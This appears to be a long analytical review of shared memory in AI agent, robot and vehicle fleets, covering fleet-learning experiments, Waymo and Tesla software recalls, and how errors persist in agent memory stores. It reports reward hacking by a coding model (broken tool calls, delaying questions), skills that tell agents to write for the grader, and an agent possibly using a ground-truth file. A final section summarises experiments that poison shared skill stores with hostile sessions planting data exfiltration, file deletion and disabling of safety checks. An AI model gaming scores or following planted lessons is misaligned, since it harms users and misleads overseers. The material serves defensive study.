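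| Memory stores and dreaming (Anthropic) | Sessions the developer chooses | Sessions with write access; dreaming writes a new store | Nobody for direct writes; the developer for a dream's output | None automatic | Old versions, for at least 30 days | Customers' figures, without methods |
| Team Memory (Tencent) | One owner, one agent, chosen users or a team | Team members and their agents | A reviewer, for skills | None documented | Versions, but no documented correction process | A benchmark of memory about one user |
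| Agent Memory (Salesforce) | A company's agents | The system, from agents' dealings with staff and customers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | An illustrative example |
| cq (Mozilla.ai) | One user, an organisation or the public | Users' agents; only Mozilla.ai for the public store | People | After a set period without use or confirmation | Agents flag entries; newer ones replace them | No test of its effect |

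The strongest evidence comes from Copilot, which shares facts only among people who work on the same code. The bandit calculation and ShareMem's results for lessons about the same website both suggest that sharing should help most in that setting. GitHub's seven-point result is therefore weak evidence for a store that serves a whole company, and weaker still for a public one.

GitHub could also measure what pooling adds by including a third group of developers, whose agents read only the memories from their own sessions, and comparing them with developers whose agents read everyone's. If colleagues' memories raised the merge rate from 88 to 90 percent, a gain close to ShareMem's average, a test with about 3,800 pull requests in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. GitHub's test of review comments must already have used more than four times as many observations.

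## Robots, vehicles and other fleets that retrain one shared model

None of the experiments with language-model agents shows how much a fleet improves as more agents contribute to it. Robotics experiments have tested this, because a laboratory can set anywhere from two robots to nearly a hundred to work on the same task. In what roboticists call fleet learning, many machines collect data, engineers retrain one model on all of it, and every machine gets the new version. The fleet's experience is therefore stored in the model's weights instead of in written lessons like those the language-model agents share.

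### Google's grasping robots

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an early large example from Google. Between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time picked household objects out of bins, making about 800,000 attempts in two months. A neural network learned to predict from camera images the chance that a movement would end in a successful grasp. The robots checked their own results, partly by dropping whatever they held and comparing pictures of the bin before and after. They began with random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. The researchers updated the network four times during the project, and about half of the attempts used the latest version.

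To measure the effect of more data, Levine and colleagues also trained networks on only the first part of the attempts, then tested each on 120 grasps of unfamiliar objects.

| Share of attempts used for training | Failed grasps (%) |
|---|---|
| First 12% | 47.5 |
| First 25% | 36.7 |
| First 50% | 25.0 |
| All | 17.5 |

The later attempts were more informative than the early ones because better networks made them and each involved up to ten movements instead of two. The number of attempts therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement.

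A single arm would have needed 12 to 28 months to make as many attempts. All its data would also have come from one camera and one gripper as it wore down, while the fleet's cameras and grippers all differed slightly. Levine and colleagues didn't train a network on one arm's data for comparison, so their experiment shows the value of more data but not how much of that value came from having several robots.

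### What more robots add

Two experiments from 2026 used robots made by AgiBot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks. The robots practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and received a new version of the policy every 50 training steps. People took over when a robot needed correcting, and the policy also learned from those corrections. On the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea and mixing cocktails, the average score rose from 0.79 before practice to 0.91 after. Evaluators scored each step of a task separately and gave half marks for flawed steps, so 0.91 doesn't mean 91 percent of attempts succeeded.

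*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers fleets of up to 96 robots. Their policies had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, and the policies learned by imitating the successful attempts. When a robot failed, a program took up to three seconds of observations from just before the end of the attempt, searched the whole fleet's successes for similar moments, and gave those moments more weight in training.

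Within each task, every robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size. The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
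| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Larger fleets did better on every task. In phone packing, going from 16 robots to 96 cut failed trials from 16 to 2. But in all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended up worse than the policy it started with. The drop was only two or three trials on the flower and T-shirt tasks, which could be chance, but the four robots packing phones lost 28 percentage points. The paper suggests that small fleets may collect too few successes to cover the ways the policy fails.

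Because practice time per robot was fixed, 96 robots produced about 24 times as much experience as four. Four robots practising 24 times as long might have done as well, so the table measures the combined effect of more data and more variety. An earlier stage of the same project suggests that variety matters. When the policy was trained on people's corrections to a single robot assembling stools, success on other robots fell from 63.3 to 1.7 percent, possibly because the policy adapted too closely to one robot and one operator. Success was 80 percent with four robots but only 63.3 percent with 16, perhaps because people couldn't supervise so many robots well.

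When the 16 robots packing phones trained on all their successes equally, without the search based on failures, the policy's success rate fell from 79.2 percent to 64.2 percent. The frequency of updates also mattered. The success rate was 86.7 percent with a new version every 500 training steps, 80 percent with one every 1,500 and 75 percent with one every 100. These figures would probably vary if the researchers repeated the training, and 120 trials of one trained policy don't measure that variation. Still, the results suggest that more shared experience, or faster sharing, is not always better.

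The conditions were also easier than those most agent fleets face. The robots were all of the same type and worked on one task at a time, and a person judged every attempt, including 9,834 in a one-day run with 96 robots. A fleet of coding agents does more varied work, and people seldom judge the results.

### How vehicle fleets find rare faults

Road vehicles share software on a much larger scale, but nobody has compared them with similar vehicles that learn alone. The best public records are the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, when they recall a vehicle or its software. A software recall is usually an update that can be installed without taking the car anywhere.

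Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the company found and repaired a fault in its driverless taxis. On September 22, 2025, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo tested it and then sent it to the fleet in stages.

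One car's records would probably not have revealed this fault. Waymo knows of 12 police citations related to it, the first on September 25 and the last on November 14. If all 3,067 affected cars were on the road every day between those dates, that is one citation for every 35 years of driving by one car. Citations miss some events, but a rate this low shows why a company that pools its cars' records can find problems that no individual owner would recognise as a pattern.

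The report records dates, numbers of vehicles and citations, but how well a repair works is usually the company's own judgement. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the repair yet, since it didn't reach all of them until November 17. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about collisions with gates and chains, likewise states that an update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no collision rate from before or after the update.

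None of the recall reports specifies whether engineers retrained a model or rewrote rules by hand, so they are poor evidence of how well vehicles learn from one another. They are still good evidence of how faults and repairs spread through a fleet.

### One fault in every car

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent a new release of its Full Self-Driving software to a limited group of drivers testing it. On cars running the release, two chips could lose contact when the car came out of standby, and the car could then misjudge other vehicles' speeds and brake for no reason. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), owners began to complain the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that hadn't installed it, and on the others it turned off the braking feature or restored older software. A corrected release went out on Monday, and by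 Friday all but 17 cars had it. The cause was an ordinary programming fault, like the one in the failed 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, not something a model had learned.

In a later version of the report, Tesla counted 39 complaints from 11,728 cars, or about one per 300. This rate can be used to estimate how large the first group in a staged release has to be. If complaints arrived independently at that rate, a first group of 100 cars would have had a 28 percent chance of producing at least one complaint in the same two days, and a group of 1,000 would have had a 96 percent chance.

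A rarer fault can go undetected in any first group of practical size. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another truck was towing backwards at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) calls this towing configuration exceptionally rare. The second car was no safer than the first because it had the same software, which nobody had yet been able to change.

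The school-bus fault arose from an attempt to improve how Waymo's cars predicted what others on the road would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. After a new release changed the prediction method, the software sometimes treated a car stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Testing the new method by itself might not have revealed the fault, because it came from the method's interaction with the older feature.

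Freeway construction zones have been the hardest problem to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on one day in April 2026, and seven that entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, developed a repair and installed it in every driverless car by June 29.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Three cars had driven into such zones near Burlingame on separate occasions (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had been driving on them (Aguilar Prieto,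 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two new recalls. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they cover 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. The new incidents may have had a different cause, but the earlier repair had not solved the problem, even though it reached every car.

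Two smaller recalls each followed a single event. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers a car that hit a utility pole in an alley, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers an empty car that drove into floodwater.

| Company and date of report | Vehicles | Fault | How it came to light | Spread of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | 11,728 | Braking for no reason | Owners' complaints the next morning | 99.8% within five days of release, all by November 12 |
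| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Misjudging a towed truck's path | Two collisions minutes apart | December 20 to January 12 |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a pole | One collision | Software in 5 days, maps within 16 days of the crash |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | Internal reviews and 16 collisions over two years | November 7 to December 26, 2024 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Monitoring of the fleet | November 5 to 17 |
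| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded roads | One event | Restrictions the same day; final repair still in development when Waymo filed |
| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 events on three days | June 16 to 29 |
| Rivers, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | Further incidents | Closed-lane repair still in development when Waymo filed |

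Over less than three years, the number of Waymo cars with a given fault rose tenfold simply because the fleet grew. The reports don't include the distance these cars drove or the accidents they avoided, so they can't show whether shared software makes the fleet safer overall. They show that a repair often takes weeks to reach every car, even when one company owns them all. In an agent store, both corrections and new mistakes may be available within seconds.

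### Cursor's coding models

The closest case among language-model agents is Cursor, which turns users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, into a training signal and can produce a new version every five hours. The company prefers real sessions to simulated ones because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. Cursor also retrains Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

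According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer 1.5 users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small. If the 3.13 percent figure is a relative change, users who previously sent 100 dissatisfied messages would now send about 97. The figures may also overstate the benefit, since a model trained to avoid unhappy responses can reduce complaints without writing better code.

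Tab's new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss.

The summary also describes two habits that Composer learned from its training signal. It made broken tool calls to avoid a bad score, and it asked unnecessary questions to put off edits that might score badly. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the model raises its score without doing the job better. If a curator had written "ask a question whenever an edit might displease the user" in a shared store, a reviewer could have deleted it. Because the habit was in the model's weights instead, it could be detected only through the model's behaviour.

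User responses can also reward mistakes that look like successes, such as the reversed build order. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, Cursor tests each version before releasing it, but the tests would find this error only if they included a clean machine. Cursor's figures don't isolate the value of pooling, although each round of training uses billions of tokens of text, more than any single user could supply.

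### Weights or written lessons

| | Learning in weights | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | About five hours for Composer; two months for four updates at Google in 2016 | The next session in Copilot Memory, the next day in SkillClaw |
| Testing before release | The whole model, because retraining can change any behaviour | One lesson or skill at a time, on the tasks that use it |
| Readability | Nobody can read a single lesson in the weights | Anyone with access can read it |
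| Removing one bad item | Restore an older version, or train again without the bad data | Delete or correct the text |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model, on every task | The chosen scope, if the agent finds the lesson and follows it |

Sharing written lessons is not always faster than retraining, since Cursor can retrain a model in less time than SkillClaw waits for its overnight test. The larger difference is that mistakes are harder to undo in a retrained model. If Cursor's engineers discovered a bad habit after a week, they might already have built more than 30 later versions on top of it. Going back to the version before the mistake would also discard everything useful the model had learned since. Training again without the bad data requires knowing which sessions caused the habit. Federated learning, in which participants send changes to the weights and keep their data, can make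 those sessions harder to identify.

The advantage of training lessons into the weights is that the agent doesn't have to find them or follow them as instructions. CoMIC's weak agents often failed to find guidance that a stronger agent had contributed, and an agent can ignore a lesson even when it is in the prompt. Training suits general skills, such as inspecting a file before editing it, because what the model learns is available on every task. It doesn't suit facts about one repository, such as its build order. Training every copy of a model on such facts could also reveal one customer's private practices to others.

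Vehicle fleets already combine the two approaches, and agent fleets could copy them. On the day its car entered the floodwater, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep every car away from fast roads that were likely to flood, then began work on a lasting repair. The restriction was crude, since it also kept cars off some dry roads, but the company could apply it within a day and lift it later. An agent company could likewise put a warning in the shared store as soon as it discovers a fault, and remove the warning only when a retrained model passes the relevant tests without it. It would also have to keep sessions affected by the fault out of the training data, because deleting a bad lesson from the store doesn't change a model already trained on sessions in which agents followed it.

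## How honest mistakes spread and persist in a store

A written lesson is easier to delete than a habit in a model's weights, but someone first has to notice that the lesson is wrong. This can be hard even when nobody has poisoned the store, because agents tend to copy what they retrieve, and each copy can look like further evidence that the lesson is right.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

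In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents follow past records. They ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The agents did 2,392, 2,000 and 1,200 tasks respectively. Before each task, a search retrieved one to four records of similar tasks for the agent to use as examples. Each agent had its own store, so the study shows how errors build up over time but not how they pass between users.

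Xiong and colleagues found that the more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the recorded output. They call this experience-following. If an agent copies a mistake and the store keeps the result, later tasks can retrieve two wrong records instead of one.

The researchers compared four rules for adding records. Each agent's store started with the same 100 or 180 records under every rule.

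| What the store accepted | EHRAgent, correct (%) | AgentDriver, successful (%) | CIC-IoT, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Tasks whose result matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Keeping everything was worse than learning nothing, though only slightly so for CIC-IoT. Keeping only correct work was best for all three agents.

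In a further test on AgentDriver, the researchers replaced the path in every record the agent retrieved with the correct one. When the store kept every record or used the language model to judge which records to keep, the ordinary agent fell further behind the agent with corrected records as the run went on. When the store kept only successful work, the ordinary agent eventually overtook the agent with corrected records.

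*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that errors in such stores accumulate and persist. Xiong and colleagues' results support this, but also show that a store with many errors can still be useful. When the language model judged what to store, EHRAgent's store gained 1,781 records, although the agent solved only about 750 tasks. At least 1,000 of the new records therefore came from tasks it got wrong, yet its accuracy was nearly twice that of the agent with a fixed store. Code that gives a wrong answer may still show which tables to search. AgentDriver's original records, by contrast, contained correct paths, so adding flawed records made its store worse.

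### Four ways a lesson goes wrong

A lesson may be false when the curator writes it, like the reversed build order. Checking the wording doesn't catch this kind of error. *Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes a shared memory for companies' agents from the vendor Personize.ai. Its checks look for unclear pronouns, facts that make no sense on their own, and vague times such as "last week". In a test on 40 samples, the checks reduced defects in the system's output from 8.4 to 6.3 percent. They would still pass the reversed build order, because its wording is clear.

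A lesson may also be true only in its original setting. "Always run `generate` before `build`" is good advice in one repository, but following it in another might overwrite hand-edited code. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested lessons that an agent wrote after each task by comparing its performance with and without each lesson. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but hurt on tasks just outside the range where they applied, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. When the researchers chose lessons only because they improved performance on the task they came from, errors accumulated as the agent added more. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) likewise reports that skills learned from experience help most on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure and can hurt on open-ended ones.

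Other lessons go out of date. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields and write skills as they went. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a skill for medical questions that contained several countries' vaccination schedules and included a sample answer citing guidance from 2024. The schedules will change, but the skill doesn't indicate when an agent should stop trusting them.

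Taheri tested how well a store handles such changes, using 30 pairs of contradictory facts, such as a company's old and new cloud provider. The old facts were 74 to 270 days old and the new ones at most 57. To favour recent facts, the search halved an entry's recency weight every 38 days. The new fact appeared in 25 of the 30 answers, 15 of which also mentioned the old one as background. Only one answer gave just the old fact. This is encouraging, although the data were synthetic and the test scored answers by keyword matching.

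As with Anthropic's dreaming, though, a preference for recent entries can favour a new mistake. A correct build order written a year ago would have about 1/780 of the recency weight of a reversed one written today.

Finally, a lesson may raise scores without making answers more accurate. Some of the skills in ContinualSkillBench, for example, describe what the grader looks for. One that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for financial questions instructs agents to match the number style that the "prompt/judge" expects. Opus's medical skill includes a warning that a language model may grade the answer against a list of criteria, along with advice to cover several of them. Such advice would pass a test that uses the same grader.

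### What the agent found in gt_boxes.json

A case study in the SkillClaw paper may be a more serious example. An agent received the code for SAM3, a model that finds objects in images, without documentation, and had to write a script that detected objects in four test cases and saved the predictions. The original agent gave up when files were not where it expected them. An evolved skill included advice to inspect the workspace and look for relevant files nearby. In a figure, Ma and colleagues credit this advice with helping the agent find "useful local files", including one named `gt_boxes.json`.

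In computer vision, "gt" usually stands for ground truth, meaning the correct answers, and boxes mark where objects are in an image. The file's name therefore suggests that it held the answers to the task. An agent that copied them could have scored well without running SAM3.

The paper doesn't establish that this happened, because it doesn't describe the file's contents or report whether the agent used them in its predictions. The file could have been a legitimate input, since SAM3 can accept a box around one object as an example of what to find. The skill also helped in an unrelated way, by getting the agent to adapt the code to a machine without a suitable graphics processor. There is also no evidence that the skill reached other users. It can't be identified among the published overnight decisions, and the test rejected two similar skills about finding missing files.

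Rerunning the task without the file would show whether the skill had taught the agent to cope with a disorganised workspace or to find the answers. The score would collapse only in the second case. SkillClaw's overnight test can't distinguish the two if the file is present for both the old and the new version of the skill.

### One observation that looks like ten

A lesson affects how agents work, and the curator later reads the records of that work as evidence about the lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls the result "error reproduction," in which a faulty rule shapes new trajectories and a model then writes the fault into a new rule.

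Suppose agents that work out the build order on their own get it right four times out of five, and the curator has no other reason to prefer either order. One agent chooses an order, its build succeeds, and the curator writes a lesson. The odds are four to one that the lesson is right.

Nine more agents read the lesson and use the same order. Their machines all have files left over from earlier builds, so either order would appear to work. The curator now has ten successful sessions that agree. But the nine later agents took the order from the lesson, and their builds would have succeeded whether it was right or wrong, so their sessions add no evidence. The odds that the order is right are still four to one. If all ten agents had chosen it independently, the odds would be 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. In a store with 500 lessons like this one, each with ten successful sessions, about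 100 would be wrong.

SkillClaw's curator could make such a lesson hard to change. It leaves alone whatever successful sessions support unless failures explicitly contradict it, so here it would keep the reversed order.

The store has to record which lessons each agent read before acting, to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Confirmations from different organisations, which cq weights heavily, don't solve this problem if all their agents read the lesson first. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes keeping only the trajectories, writing fresh guidance for each task, and discarding it afterwards. This stops a faulty rule from passing directly into the next version of the guidance, but the trajectories that the rule influenced stay in the store.

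### Deleting a lesson and what came from it

Suppose the reversed order has been in the store for a month. The curator has used sessions that followed it to write a release checklist with the two commands in the wrong order. It has also written a lesson that customer fields often take two builds to appear, though that delay is a symptom of the mistake. Deleting the original lesson leaves the checklist and the second lesson in place, and the curator could use the checklist to write the original lesson again.

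Everything that came from a lesson can be traced only if provenance records show which sessions and earlier lessons the curator used for each lesson, and which lessons, in which versions, the agent had read in each session. A program could then follow these links from the reversed order to the checklist and the advice about customer fields. The curator could withdraw both and rewrite them using only sessions in which the agent had not seen the reversed order. If nearly every agent had read it, the fleet would have to run new sessions without it.

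SkillClaw's session files list the skills an agent used, and its notes on each edit list the sessions that led to it, although one mode doesn't keep those notes between rounds. Taheri's system links each memory to its source text and the model that extracted it, but not to other memories that influenced the source. Neither paper tests removing derived lessons.

Correcting a lesson's text may leave some of the problem behind. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 online discussions twice, once with a hostile first participant and once with a constructive one. Later agents saw a running summary and the message they were answering. A program rated toxicity from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as safe. Every summary was rated safe, but later replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.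 Rewriting the summaries reduced this gap only from 0.140 to 0.086, while cleaning each message before it entered the summary reduced it to less than 0.001.

Cleaning the messages also changed what later agents read directly, which may explain part of its advantage. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the original gap was only 0.015, and rewriting the summaries cut it to 0.003. A hostile tone differs from a factual error. Still, the results are a reason to discard bad sessions and write a lesson again instead of patching the finished text.

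A correction may also fail to enter the store. Taheri's system skips a new memory if its embedding is more than 0.92 similar to an existing one. "Run `generate` before `build`" and "run `build` before `generate`" contain the same words, so the system might discard the correction as a duplicate. *KEEPER* (2026) cites the MATCHA study's finding that similarity scores of this kind can fail to detect contradictions. In Taheri's own test, the system skipped 162 duplicates without losing any distinct facts, but the test covered only five sources on one subject.

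### When stores correct themselves

Stores can also improve by deleting records that lead to bad results. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record after about five uses if the tasks that used it went badly on average. The table shows how many percentage points the rule added to each agent's score. In each row, the same judge decided what to add and what to delete.

| Who judged the results | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
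|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison with the correct answers | +3.76 | +0.87 | +4.34 |
| A language model | +0.69 | −3.02 | −7.59 |

The same rule repaired the store when the judge was reliable but usually damaged it otherwise, because a poor judge also deletes good records. Using a better model as the judge may not fix this. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that store their own failures with inflated scores, which makes later searches more likely to return them. Regrading the records with a stronger model, or one from a different family, did not automatically repair the store, because the new grader may share the first one's bias.

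Deleting records that agents seldom retrieve doesn't require a judge. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, these deletions shrank the stores by 60 to 85 percent and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Like Copilot's expiry rule, this method keeps mistakes that agents retrieve often.

ContinualSkillBench shows that agents can keep learning without their mistakes outweighing the gains. Its agents received a score and feedback after every task. They outscored agents that started afresh each time in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and by an average of 7.1 points across all 15. The two declines were smaller than one point. However, Guan and colleagues found that written skills were not the main reason for the improvement. In a comparison covering two models and three fields, agents that started afresh averaged 46.9 percent. Those that kept their earlier work and feedback in context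 averaged 58.5 percent without writing skills and 58.2 percent with them. Skills helped more on tasks with one exact answer than on open-ended ones. The scores don't show whether agents corrected bad skills or learned enough elsewhere to make up for them.

Ordinary use rarely provides frequent feedback of this kind, but pooled records can reveal unusual failures sooner, as they did with Waymo's cars and school buses. Suppose one machine in a hundred has no leftover files. An agent working alone would have to use the reversed order 69 times to have an even chance of seeing it fail. If a thousand instances each used it once, about ten builds would fail, possibly on the same day.

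A rule based on average results would still keep the lesson, because 99 percent of its builds appear to succeed. A curator that reads the ten failures could notice that they all show the same error and come from clean machines. Running both orders on a clean machine would then show which is right, however many successes the store had recorded for the wrong one.

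## Experiments that plant bad lessons in a shared store

A curator has some chance of noticing the reversed build order because it fails on clean machines, but an attacker can choose a lesson that never makes a task fail. If a planted lesson tells agents to send a copy of every finished spreadsheet to an outside address, users still get correct spreadsheets and the sessions look successful. Citations wouldn't expose it either. GitHub's agents caught false memories that contradicted the code, but an instruction like this one doesn't contradict anything in the files.

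An attacker needs only an ordinary account whose sessions feed the store to plant a bad lesson. Ma and colleagues designed SkillClaw's curator to turn those sessions into skills without manual review.

### Three hostile records in thirty

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this on SkillClaw in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. In each trial, the curator read 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of them from the attacker, and updated the spreadsheet skill. The attacker wanted the update to add one of four harmful behaviours to the skill, and the attack counted as a success if it did. The researchers used harmless stand-ins, such as a made-up address.

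It did in 546 of 600 trials, or 91 percent. The table shows how many of the 25 trials succeeded for each curator model and behaviour.

| Curator model | Sending out confidential data | Deleting source files | Using an untrusted software source | Disabling safety checks | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 70 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 94 |
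| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 resisted best, mainly because it usually left out the untrusted software source. It still added the instruction to disable safety checks in 24 of 25 trials, so a model that avoids one kind of harm may not avoid another. In a separate test with four curator models, the attack succeeded in 490 of 600 trials in which the curator had to write a new skill from scratch.

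### Why repetition counts for more than share

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of hostile records and the total number of records.

| Hostile records | All records | Hostile share | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The attack succeeded 20 percent of the time with one planted record in 30 and 88 percent of the time with three in 100, even though the share of planted records was about the same. The curator is supposed to ignore accidents and keep whatever recurs, and two or three odd sessions that agree look more like a common practice than a single one does.

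Honest records do little to counteract hostile ones because they contain no evidence about the planted behaviour. For example, a user who never sent a spreadsheet to the outside address has not shown that sending it is wrong. Adding more honest users therefore gives less protection than one might expect. When the batch grew from 30 records to 100, successful attacks fell from 25 to 22, a drop small enough to be chance.

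Nobody tested batches larger than 100, and a fleet may produce thousands of sessions a day. The share of sessions that are hostile matters again if the curator reads only a sample. If a developer randomly picked the 100 sessions for one of Anthropic's dreams from 10,000, an attacker would need about 300 hostile sessions to get three into the sample on average. SkillClaw groups sessions by skill, so three hostile sessions could be most of the evidence for a rarely used skill.

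### From a poisoned skill to a harmful action

These results cover only the text of a skill, and several things could still prevent harm to users. Chen and colleagues never had an agent carry out the planted behaviour. They also ran only one round of updates, so they didn't measure whether agents following the skill would produce sessions that seemed to confirm it, as happens with honest mistakes.

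The experiment also left two optional checks switched off, one that judges the quality of sessions and one that tests a new skill before release. This setup is realistic, since *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes SkillClaw as "ungated", with every session going to the curator. It is unclear whether the checks would have helped, because they assess quality, not whether sources are trustworthy. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, agents with a poisoned skill fully solved 20, compared with 18 for agents without any skill, so the poisoned skill could well pass a test of usefulness.

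A different design reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Trace2Skill, a system that analyses successful and failed sessions separately before merging their lessons, adopted the planted behaviour in 369 of 600 trials, again when three of the 30 records were hostile. It accepted the instruction to disable safety checks in only 28 of 150 trials, compared with 146 of 150 for SkillClaw, but it accepted the instruction to delete source files in 124 of 150. A filter tuned to the attacks that work on one system could therefore miss those that work on another.

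*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) independently retested the same method nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on another system, AutoSkill. None of the resulting skills contained the complete planted behaviour, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts. If the true success rate on Trace2Skill were 61.5 percent, as in the original experiment, the chance of nine straight failures would be about 1 in 5,000. The two set-ups must have differed in some important way, perhaps in the model or the planted behaviour.

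In their main comparison, however, Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents using the resulting skills made the errors the attacker wanted. By that measure, the same method succeeded 7 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the task and system. On a paraphrase-recognition test with Trace2Skill, it succeeded 29 percent of the time with 5 planted records, 62 percent with 10, and 94 percent with 15. Zhang and colleagues also developed an attack that used only records of correct, verified work, and it succeeded in 18 to 96 percent of cases. Accepting only successful sessions helps against honest mistakes but would not have stopped this attack.

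In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) also had agents use the poisoned skills. Their attacker could only submit tasks and read the replies. The planted rule called for a harmless action, and only on tasks that contained a certain cue. With one of the models tested, agents both completed the task and carried out the planted action on 46 percent of cued tasks with a system called SkillOpt and on 51 percent with Trace2Skill. They completed 50 and 52 percent of cued tasks overall, so they carried out the planted action on more than nine in ten of the tasks they completed.

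The rule also persisted through up to five more SkillOpt updates based on honest sessions, after which the attack's success rate was still between 42 and 47 percent. Replacing the models with versions built to act as safeguards lowered the rate from 53.9 to 43.3 percent for a small model but raised it from 47.8 to 51.7 percent for a larger one. Half of the 40 sessions in the main test were hostile, a much larger share than in the SkillClaw experiment, but five hostile sessions were enough for a success rate of 39 percent. Luo and colleagues did not test a store that pools many users' sessions, but they argue that such stores face the same threat.

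### Requiring support from independent users

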